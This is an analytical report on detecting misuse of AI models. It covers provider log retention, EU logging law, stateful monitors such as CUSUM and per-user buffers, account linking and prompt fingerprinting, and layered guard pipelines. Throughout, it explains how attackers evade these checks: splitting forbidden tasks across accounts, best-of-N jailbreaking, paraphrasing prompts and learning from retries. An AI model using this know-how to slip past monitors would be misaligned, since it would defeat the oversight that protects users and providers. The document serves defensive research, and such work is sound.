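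Another possibility, which seems less intrusive, is to store only the exchanges that a check has flagged. In the earlier example of a million requests, all but 90 of the 10,089 flagged exchanges came from innocent customers, and the bank would keep those customers' messages longest. It would delete the ten malicious requests that the check missed, so a guard retrained on this store would mostly learn from attacks that it already recognised. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged messages would show what ordinary traffic looks like, but it would help little with retraining, since the sample would contain on average a tenth of one missed attack.

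Aggregated analysis is meant to let an organisation learn from conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, a program groups similar conversations by their embeddings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out personal details. Clio drops groups that involve too few people. With a system like this, an analyst at a bank could see that many customers ask how to manage a relative's account, which might justify improving the page about authorising someone.

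Anthropic reported that Clio also helped it find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Together the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. A system like this would not flag the brother, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and he sent only two messages.

Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work. Clio has to process conversations before it can summarise them, so somebody must still store the text for a while. Investigators looking into particular accounts also need more than a summary.

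In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators split the work into small technical tasks and claimed to be doing defensive testing for a security firm. Many of those tasks would have looked like ordinary security work on their own, but investigators could recognise the campaign by looking at the activity as a whole. The account comes from the company that sells the model and runs the monitoring, and it can't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

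### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for storing data from business customers whose programs call the company's models through an API. If a classifier flags an exchange as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers personal accounts, gives the same periods for flagged chats.

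OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order remained in force for several months.

Businesses can ask for less logging. OpenAI offers two arrangements, both subject to its approval. "Modified Abuse Monitoring" keeps customers' content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, and "Zero Data Retention" goes further. Under either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

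| Arrangement | Ordinary prompts and answers | What the provider may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard API | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged text, up to 2 years; scores, up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, personal accounts | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | The same, plus de-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored once the answer has gone out | Flagged text, up to 2 years; classifier results |
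| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days | Flagged text |
| OpenAI, standard API | Removed from logs after 30 days | Whatever the law requires |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not retained | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

Both companies' zero-retention terms have exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges despite the contract, and OpenAI keeps the flagged images because the law requires it to report them. A customer can also lose zero retention by accident, because Anthropic's system doesn't block zero-retention customers from using features that have to store data. If a developer at the bank sends requests in batches, Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days, and uploaded files may stay until someone deletes them.

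### What zero retention does to detection

A classifier can still run under a zero-retention contract, because it examines each exchange while the text is in memory. The provider, however, cannot compare exchanges later. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

Suppose someone steals a company's API key and sends 300 variations of a prompt in ten minutes, each scoring 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50. The check flags nothing, so the provider stores no text. Anthropic does keep the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts. If those results include scores below the threshold, the pattern would look fairly suspicious. But nobody could read the prompts to find out whether the sender was a thief, a hired tester or a novelist whose software had a persistent bug.

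Anthropic ended zero retention on its strongest models from 9 June 2026. It required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, on every cloud platform that offers them. Anthropic argued that espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests, so finding them requires keeping prompts and answers for a time.

In August, OpenAI was testing a different approach, called "Private Safety Processing", with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system is meant to identify patterns of misuse across related interactions while OpenAI retains none of the data and receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical paper alongside it.

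Anthropic then made a partial concession to its customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that customers can choose to hold their own encryption keys and to have the review fully automated. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic aims to make it broadly available in autumn 2026.

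Both designs still rely on some record of earlier requests to detect misuse, but they try to change who holds it. This should work well when an outsider is using a stolen key, because the customer wants the attacker caught. It is less reassuring when the customer is misusing the model. A log in the customer's own cloud account is good evidence only if the customer can't edit it or switch it off, and the reliability of a safety signal depends on the program that decides when to send it.

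Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This means Anthropic does not keep the records for them that it described in June as necessary. Perhaps it already knows these customers well enough for the risk to be small. Otherwise, the two positions are hard to reconcile.

### Logging duties in European law

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam grading, border control and judging whether someone is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A chat assistant that answers questions about accounts would normally fall outside both annexes, but one that helped decide who gets a loan would probably count as high-risk.

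Three articles deal with logs. *Article 12*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record, over their lifetime, events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system and to monitoring it in use. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

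Article 19 requires providers, the firms that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change either period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so a bank would need to check that law for its actual retention period.

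Article 12 sets no retention period, and its phrase "over the lifetime of the system" refers to how long the system must be able to record events. OWASP misreads the article, or at best summarises it loosely, when its guidance cites it among rules under which firms are expected to keep records for several years.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

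The Omnibus may encourage monitoring of some systems outside the high-risk group sooner than that. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Its preamble lists abuse detection, filters and limits on use as examples of safeguards.

The GDPR already applies to the bank's assistant, whether or not the system is high-risk. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and its storage limitation principle forbids keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Health information needs a further legal justification, which is awkward for a log because nobody can predict which customer will mention an illness.

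The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 12 requires records of relevant events, but not every word of every conversation. A bank with a high-risk system could therefore keep the times, scores, versions and actions for six months or more, and delete the full text after 30 days unless it needs the text for an investigation. If the sister complained in the third month, the bank could still establish that customer 7F31's question had a guard score of 0.70 and received a limited answer, but it could no longer show her what he had asked.

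## Following a purpose across turns, sessions and accounts

Even when Requests A and B are both in the bank's log, a program or a member of staff still has to read them together. Researchers use the term "stateful defence" for a check that uses earlier requests as well as the current one. It is mainly meant to catch decomposition, in which a user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look acceptable. The check has to identify which requests belong together, which is easy within one conversation but much harder when the requests come from several accounts.

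### Adding up a conversation

Suppose a customer mentions that his sister uses the same bank, then asks what happens when somebody forgets a password, whether a reset works from another phone, and whether the bank would notify the account's owner. People who have lost a phone ask the same questions, so no single message justifies a refusal, but the conversation looks more suspicious with each one.

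CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a statistical rule for noticing gradual changes of this kind. A program gives message i a score s(i), which is positive if the message is more typical of harmful conversations than of ordinary ones, and negative if it is less typical. The program then updates a running total:

G(i) = max(0, G(i−1) + s(i))

The total starts at 0, and the program raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 3. The table shows this customer and a second one, whose messages all score close to zero.

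| Message | First customer's score | Total | Second customer's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first customer sets off the alarm with his fourth message. The second never gets past 0.2.

The scores are natural logarithms of likelihood ratios. A score of 1.5 means that the message is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in an ordinary one. A total of 3 means that the recent messages are about 20 times as likely in a harmful conversation. Because harmful conversations are rare, a conversation with that total can still be more likely to be ordinary than harmful.

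The total can't fall below 0, which stops a user from building up credit. Without this floor, ten friendly messages at −0.5 each would take the total to −5, and the first customer's three suspicious messages would only raise it to −1.5. But he can still put friendly messages between the suspicious ones, so that the total falls back towards 0 before each new suspicious message.

A theorem by Lorden shows that, for a given limit on false alarms, CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible. The theorem assumes that scores average below zero in ordinary conversations and above zero once an attack has begun. The second customer's scores average −0.05. He may be innocent, or he may be an attacker who words everything blandly, which would leave CUSUM with no sustained rise in scores to detect.

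### The monitor in the 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues, who also audited the filters for single messages, ran a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 conversations of four messages each. The attackers got a forbidden answer in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.11%). It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%). The monitor was therefore slightly less likely to flag a successful attack than a conversation without a forbidden answer.

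The monitor's flag rate didn't track how often each model gave forbidden answers either. DeepSeek gave forbidden answers in 75.7% of its conversations and the monitor flagged 12.7% of them, while Gemma gave them in 21.0% and the monitor flagged 26.8%.

These figures are poor evidence against the monitor that inspired the test. The published design has a model read the whole conversation after every message, but it doesn't specify how to accumulate evidence from one message to the next. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM for this and gave it a separate score for each turn. A question about whether the owner would get a notification is unremarkable when scored alone, because much of what makes it suspicious comes from the three messages before it.

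Half the records came from a scorer that looks for keywords and half from one that uses a language model, but the paper reports only the combined result. The keyword scorer would probably miss polite messages, so the language-model scorer may have done much better than the combined result suggests. Many of the 3,474 "false alarms" were probably attacks that the model refused, since the conversations in this test were decomposition attacks, and a bank would want an alarm for those.

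Pratap and colleagues report that the original monitor stopped 93% of attacks on DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into pieces. They suggest the gap arose because the pieces in that collection were more suspicious individually. That may contribute, but their own scoring rule seems at least as likely a cause.

### Monitors that read the whole dialogue

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three monitors that judge a conversation as a whole. One, DecomposedHarm, judges the accumulated dialogue together with the current request. Another, TurnGate, looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful set, so that it can block that answer and allow the ones before it. In the bank's conversation, TurnGate might allow an explanation of how password resets work, then block an answer about whether the owner would find out.

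The third, Paranoid Monitors, separates the record of what happened from the judgement about it. Sun and colleagues adapted this idea by having a model turn each request into a short, neutral note of the operation, the objects and the effect. The same model then judged the notes in a separate step, without the original messages. This gives the model less to read and makes a user's friendly tone or invented story less likely to affect the judgement.

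All three reported positive results, which, according to Sun and colleagues, came from settings where the monitor had access to the full history of the answers the user combined. If the customer asks his first two questions on Monday and the others on Thursday, a monitor that starts afresh with each conversation processes two short, unremarkable exchanges separately.

### One account over time

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misuse spread over many sessions. People applied for remote jobs under false identities and had a language model help with each step, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. Honest applicants send the same requests, so the provider had to look at many of them together to find the fraud.

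Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker, and existing test questions were unsuitable. Strong models answered many of them without hesitation, and weak models that anyone can download already knew the answers to others. Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, first published in June 2025 and later revised, therefore filters its questions. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions on biology from a public collection to make them more dangerous. A question stayed in only if

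- three strong models agreed on the answer,
- a version of Claude refused it, and
- weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The first filter left 4,042 questions, the second left 1,227, and 50 remained at the end, about 1% of those generated. A smaller set of 15 covers cybersecurity.

The table shows the percentage of the biology questions an attacker got right with each model's help, using at most twelve calls per question. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods.

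| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition made the most difference with GPT-5, the model that refused most firmly. It refused nearly all the questions when they were asked whole, but answered about 48% of the pieces. With Gemini, which answered most of the questions anyway, an ordinary jailbreak worked better than decomposition.

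The step from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker gained. The published examples have four options each, so someone who ignored GPT-5 and guessed would get about 25% right. The "correct" answers are those that three models agreed on, and no expert checked them. The gain also depends on the attacker's own model. An attacker using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, needed GPT-5's help, but one using the much larger Qwen3-235B got 73% right with or without GPT-5. Stronger open models have come out since, so an attacker today would have less reason to involve a guarded model on these questions.

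### Keeping each user's worst messages

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

The first check was on single messages. The harmful items were pieces of the refused questions, and the harmless ones were pieces of similar questions that leading models answer. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces. After training on a fifth of the data, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the pieces.

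Giving the judge a user's most recent messages worked when half of an attacker's messages were harmful. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the judge no longer sees the harmful messages once an attacker has sent enough harmless ones.

Brown and colleagues used a buffer that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious messages, however old they are. Each time a message arrives, the program scores it, and a language model then reads the 30 together and decides whether the user looks harmful. The bank's buffer for customer 7F31 would hold both Request A, with a guard score of 0.98, and Request B, with 0.70, even if the customer asked a hundred questions about opening hours in between.

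The buffer raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model that reasons better about its input. The history therefore helps if the judge is capable enough to use it.

Even with an AUC of 0.86, a detector flags many innocent users. The table shows the share of flags that were correct when the threshold was set to catch 90% of harmful items.

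| Share of the attacker's messages that are harmful | Single-message check | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The comparison overstates the buffer's advantage. The single-message check flags messages, and harmful messages become rarer further down the table, so a larger share of its flags will be wrong. The buffer flags users, and the proportion of users who are attackers stays the same however diluted their harmful messages are. The last row is also hard to interpret because each user in the main test had at most 400 messages. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about two thirds of even the longest histories would contain no harmful message.

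Brown and colleagues' table has a column headed "FPR", the usual abbreviation for false positive rate, with values for the buffer between 81% and 88%. In every row this figure and the share of correct flags add up to exactly 100%, so the column evidently gives the share of flags that were wrong. The share of innocent users who got flagged is a different number, and it depends on how many of the test users were harmful, which the paper doesn't report. If it was one in ten, the first row of the table implies that the buffer flagged about 43% of innocent users:

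f = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.813) / (0.187 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43

A bank couldn't block customers on that basis. It could use the buffer to decide whose next request gets a slower check, or raise the threshold and accept missing more attackers.

The buffer is also hard to combine with a short retention period, because it needs old messages from every customer, innocent or not.

### Linking accounts

A buffer for each account fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that repeatedly opening accounts and finding new ways to pay is a burden, and may look odd to the provider. They also point to the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved, which suggests that action against accounts can work even against sophisticated attackers. But Anthropic didn't say how the attackers divided their work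 among accounts, so the case doesn't show how well such action would work against someone who did only a little in each one.

A provider can look for links between accounts in metadata, such as shared payment details, internet addresses or times of use. If it fails to link an attacker's two accounts, each history looks harmless, but if it mistakenly links two people, their innocent questions may look alarming together. The brother and sister in the bank's example might well share an internet connection, as might a few thousand students at a university.

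Similar requests are another clue. Sun and colleagues describe TwinGate, which works without any metadata. It encodes the aim of each request, searches all users' traffic for earlier requests with a matching aim, and lets a decision about one of them carry over to the next. Another system groups similar transcripts from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a judge. Either system might detect forty customers sending near-copies of Request B in an afternoon.

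The pieces of a decomposed task need not resemble each other, though, and unrelated people often want the same thing. In Sun and colleagues' tests, when TwinGate was set so that it blocked few innocent requests for the pieces of a forbidden task, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The two papers have the same first author and one other researcher in common, so careless testing by a rival doesn't explain the result.

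### Recognising someone by their prompts

People also have habits of wording. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, tested whether these habits can identify someone from a single prompt. They took 20,680 prompts from WildChat, 20 from each of 1,034 "users". WildChat has no names or accounts, so each user is a scrambled internet address, which may represent a whole household.

Their best method combined the words and word pairs a user tends to choose with an embedding of the prompt's meaning. Given a new prompt, it identified the right user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Word choice alone reached 63.0%. Ten measures of style, such as sentence length and the amount of punctuation, reached only 24.9%, because the same person writes differently when asking for code than when asking for a recipe.

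This is a surprisingly good result for prompts with a median length of 98 characters. Some of it probably reflects what people write about rather than how they write. A customer who always asks about his mortgage is easy to recognise by the word "mortgage". Patel and colleagues also favoured the heaviest users, and none of the four filters they list removes near-identical prompts, so someone who pasted the same template 20 times would have been very easy to identify.

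Linking accounts is harder than the test that produced the 64.2%, because in that test the right user was always on the list. A provider looking at a new account has to decide whether it belongs to anyone it knows. Patel and colleagues set a threshold at which 1% of prompts from people not on the list were matched to someone on it. At that threshold, the word-based method recognised only 16.6% of prompts from people who were on the list. Recognition also gets harder as the list grows, and a large provider has many millions of users. The word-based method was right 76.9% of the time with 100 users and 62.3% of the time with 1,034.

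Replacing adjectives and adverbs with synonyms barely changed the success rate, but having a language model paraphrase the whole prompt cut it from 64.2% to 42.9%. That is still more than 400 times the rate for guessing, although Patel and colleagues say the signal "vanishes" under paraphrase. A paraphrase keeps the subject, which would explain why the rate stays so far above chance. But an attacker who has a language model write his requests from the start may leave very little personal style to find.

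The loss of privacy mostly affects people who aren't attackers. Patel and colleagues call prompts a "surveillance surface" because a service can identify people from them without asking for anything or telling them. Someone who uses a separate account to keep questions about an illness away from her name wouldn't know that her phrasing had linked the two accounts. She is also much less likely than an attacker to disguise her phrasing with a paraphrasing program.

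### What request records cannot show

Each of these clues is imperfect. Sun and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how reliably even a better model could answer by combining them.

Suppose a forbidden task requires the answers to three questions, each harmless alone, and three accounts with no visible connection ask one question each. The accounts could belong to one man who combines the answers at home, or to three strangers who never meet. The bank receives the same words at the same times from the same accounts in either case, so any rule it applies to those records must produce the same decisions. Answering all three questions therefore helps the attacker if the accounts are his, while refusing one wrongs a stranger if they are not.

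Analysing the same records more cleverly doesn't help, because embeddings, summaries, guard scores and the model's draft answers all come from those records and so are also identical in the two worlds. The bank can use them to learn more about what a question means, but not about where the answer will go.

A bank can still make reasonable guesses despite the proof. If accounts that appear on the same day and ask related questions usually belong to one person, the bank can act on that pattern. But it has to learn the pattern from evidence other than the requests, since they never show who shared the answers afterwards. An attacker who knows about the pattern can also avoid it.

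### The price of protection

A defender that can't tell which requests belong to the attacker can still block a piece of the task for everybody. Suppose the task needs three pieces, and that for every attacker, ten innocent people want the first piece, four want the second and twenty want the third. Refusing everyone who asks for the second piece stops the attack and turns away the fewest innocent people. If the defender will accept only one wrongful refusal per attacker on average, it can refuse the second piece only a quarter of the time, and the attacker succeeds the other three quarters of the time.

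Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better when the attacker's requests look the same as everyone else's and he gets one attempt at each piece:

lowest attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is the average number of innocent requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the example, B is 1 and D is 4.

The defender can refuse fewer innocent requests if innocent users are recognisable. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.54% of the innocent requests for the same pieces if each of those also came from a new account, but only about 0.80% if the innocent requests for each piece kept coming from the same familiar source. In the second case, the defender could refuse the first request from any unfamiliar account, and established users would hardly notice. This would suit a bank, whose customers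 are mostly established users, better than a free public chatbot, which gets new users all day.

This advantage doesn't survive if the attacker can try again. Let β be the share of innocent requests that the defender is willing to refuse, R the number of attempts allowed for each piece, and d the share of innocent demand that the defender would have to turn away to stop every task. Then

lowest attack success rate = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β)))

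With β at 1% and d at 5.06%, a value from the experiments, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time with one attempt, 90% with two and 96% with five. To stop someone who tries five times, the defender has to refuse all five attempts, and also repeatedly refuses innocent people who want the same thing and try again.

That result depends on counting every refusal. If the bank counts each innocent customer once, however often the assistant refuses him, R drops out of the formula and the attacker's rate stays at 80%. Counting customers seems more sensible for a bank, because a customer refused five times has still lost only one answer.

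Retries also let the attacker see which requests get through, a second advantage that doesn't depend on the counting method. If a way of asking for a piece passes 30% of the time, and the service treats each attempt as new, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a learning program given only whether each request passed reached a success rate of 99.4%, against 47.2% for an attacker who never changed his approach. The defender gets no comparable feedback, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent person.

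### Ten policies on the same traffic

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks for cyber misuse, which they ran only in a sealed environment. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and the attacker's own model couldn't do it alone. Together, the tasks needed 365 pieces of code. The researchers had language models write requests for the same pieces in innocent settings, and kept 11,393 of these requests after checking that the answers worked. They also used up to 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from WildChat.

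The comparison covered ten policies. One was no defence, and another had privileged access to an exact list of which request supplies which piece. The other eight were practical methods, including versions of the monitors described above. A policy was acceptable if it refused at most 1% of the matched innocent requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The table shows six of the results, in per cent, when the attacker had one attempt.

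| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100 | 0 | 0.498 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of earlier requests, read by a judge | 97.64 | 0.641 | 0.135 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.44 | 1.377 | 0 |
| Exact list of pieces, counted across all accounts | 0 | 22.34 | 0 |

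No policy both stopped the attacks and kept within the limits. The policy with the exact list stopped every attack, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the innocent people who wanted the same code. When it counted pieces separately for each account, it refused nobody, but an attacker who used a new account for each request always succeeded. On kinds of task new to the defences, with many innocent requests for the same code, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all by the second.

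Five of the eight practical monitoring methods could tell a request for one of the pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But none could reliably tell an attacker's request from an innocent one for the same piece. Several seemed to at first, until Sun and colleagues noticed that all the innocent requests began with the same 162 characters. Once they removed this opening, the AUCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

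The failures of the practical monitors are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. To save money, the four monitors that relied on a general language model as a judge all used one with only two billion parameters. The judge was given at most the first 400 characters of each request, which for most of the innocent requests cut off the text before the question. A stronger judge with the full text might have been noticeably better at recognising what people wanted. But it wouldn't have beaten the exact list, which is the result the argument depends on.

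The number of innocent people who want the same pieces in practice matters more. Sun and colleagues chose this number themselves, because no public data show who combines answers from different accounts. When they cut the innocent requests to one for each attack request, the policy with the summary let through only about 40% of attacks on the first attempt, rising to 84% after five. A monitor may therefore work reasonably well for rare, specialised knowledge but very poorly for common code.

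### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues also included a hypothetical defender who knows which accounts share their answers. It stopped every attack and refused no innocent request, because it only had to withhold the last piece from the group that already held the others. The real policies lacked this information, so the remedies the researchers list either supply some of it or make it less important.

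Verifying identity is the most direct way to link a person's accounts. If every account belongs to a known person, the provider can keep one history for each person, and an attacker can't escape that history by opening a new account. Brown and colleagues note that the law already requires banks to verify their customers, and suggest that AI providers might one day do something similar. Verification takes away users' anonymity and excludes people without identity documents. Privacy-preserving credentials, which can let someone prove that they are a distinct person without revealing which one, would reduce the loss of anonymity. Neither kind of check shows whether two verified people are working together.

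Charging for new accounts makes an attack more expensive even if the provider never learns who the attacker is. Suppose a task has four pieces and each takes five attempts, all from different accounts. At 10p an account the attack costs £2, and at £50 it costs £1,000. The higher price would deter a man who hopes to take £2,000 from his sister and might get caught, but not a government. It would also deter many honest newcomers, so a provider might charge it only for the capabilities that worry it most. The charge would also make it harder to get around limits on the number of requests.

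The provider can also limit what it hands over. If the assistant runs code itself in a restricted environment and returns only the result, the user has less to combine with other pieces. The provider can also give certain answers only to authorised people, as Anthropic does for vetted security testers. Neither measure requires the provider to know who is sharing answers with whom.

The bank can follow a purpose more easily than most firms because it knows who its customers are. The brother will probably ask everything from one account, where a buffer of his worst messages could link Requests A and B. But he could ask a public chatbot the general questions about passwords and phones and ask the bank's assistant only the last one, in which case the bank would have no record of the others.

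## Combining the checks and testing them

### A pipeline in order of cost

Every check described so far misses some rewritten requests and blocks some honest customers, so a bank would normally run several in sequence. The checks that need the least computation should come first, so that the more demanding ones run only on messages that are still undecided.

The software first normalises the message, which includes decoding standard formats and merging look-alike letters. It then compares the message's fingerprint with those of refused requests, and a guard model scores any message that doesn't match. If the score falls between 0.5 and 0.9, a larger model states what the customer wants. The assistant then writes its reply, and the system runs another check on it and logs the exchange for later review.

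Suppose a customer sends Request A, which nobody has sent before, and Request B an hour later. Another customer sends Request C the next day. The table uses the same illustrative scores as before.

| Stage | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Ordinary letters, no encoding: pass on | The same | The same |
| Fingerprint lookup | Nothing similar in the store: pass on | 0.72 against Request A, below the threshold of 0.9: pass on | 0.97 against Request A: refuse |
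| Guard model | 0.98, above 0.9: refuse, then store the fingerprint | 0.70, uncertain: pass on | Doesn't run |
| Intent inference | Doesn't run | He wants to get into his sister's account and doesn't mention her consent: withhold the login steps | Doesn't run |
| Answer check | Fixed refusal, nothing to check | The reply only explains how she can authorise him: send it | Fixed refusal, nothing to check |
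| Log | Text, score, versions, refusal | Text, score, stated aim, limited answer | Text, matching fingerprint, refusal |
| Review over time | One refusal: no action | Second attempt at the same aim within an hour: a member of staff looks | No link to the first customer: no action |

Running a cheap guard first saves a lot of money. Chang and colleagues put the cost of GuardrailAgent's input check at about $0.006 for each message it stops. At that price, checking a million messages would cost $6,000. If the cheap guard passed on only the 5% it was unsure about, GuardrailAgent's checks would cost $300.

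However, a forbidden request that the guard scores at 0.4 skips the intent step, and only the assistant's own refusal or the answer check can then stop it. The bank could also run intent inference on a random sample of low-scoring messages to estimate how many forbidden requests the guard misses.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks each examine every forbidden request and miss 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 4% of the requests (20% of 20%). If the same rewritten requests get past both, the two checks combined still miss 20%.

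Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers makes the combination look very safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance of every safeguard failing is one in ten billion, if the failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

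Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that examine the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two checks with miss rates of 20%, the joint miss rate is 4% + ρ × 16%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the rate for independent checks.

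Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations for checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, the bank's two checks together would miss about 11%.

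Combining a judge with written rules worked better. A set of 174 rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. A check's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. For example, extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's own miss rate by about a fifth but caught none of the actions that any three judges had all missed.

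The bank shouldn't expect keyword rules to help this much. A command to delete a database has to contain particular code, but Request B needs no particular word. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapted to the checks. The result better supports the more general policy of pairing checks that use different evidence. A second guard checks the same polite sentence as the first, while access control uses the bank's record of who owns the account.

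Some requests are also hard for every check, so even checks that work differently tend to miss the same ones. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to this, depending on how he measures difficulty. Request B is hard for every check because its text doesn't show whether the sister agreed.

### How much an answer check adds

Chang and colleagues found that a second stage can add little in practice. They selected jailbreak prompts that had already obtained a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B. This excluded failed attacks, which make a defence look better. The table gives the results for this harder set as percentages. AutoDefense is a group of language models that examine only the answer.

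| Defence | Missed by the input check | Share of those caught by the answer check | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2 | 3.1 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8 | 13.7 | 64.8 |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7 | 15.9 | 88.5 |
| AutoDefense | – | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Llama Guard 4 caught 59.2% of the prompts at the input. Its answer check caught 13.7% of the rest, which added 5.6 percentage points. GuardrailAgent's answer check added only 2.2 points, so its advantage comes almost entirely from its input check.

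The table doesn't establish that the two stages fail on the same attacks. Llama Guard 4 would show the same result if its answer check caught 14% of all prompts, regardless of what the input check did. To distinguish an answer check that misses the same attacks as the input check from one that is weak overall, Chang and colleagues would also need to report how many prompts each answer check catches when it runs on all of them. In either case, a bank that added one of these answer checks would get much less protection than it might expect.

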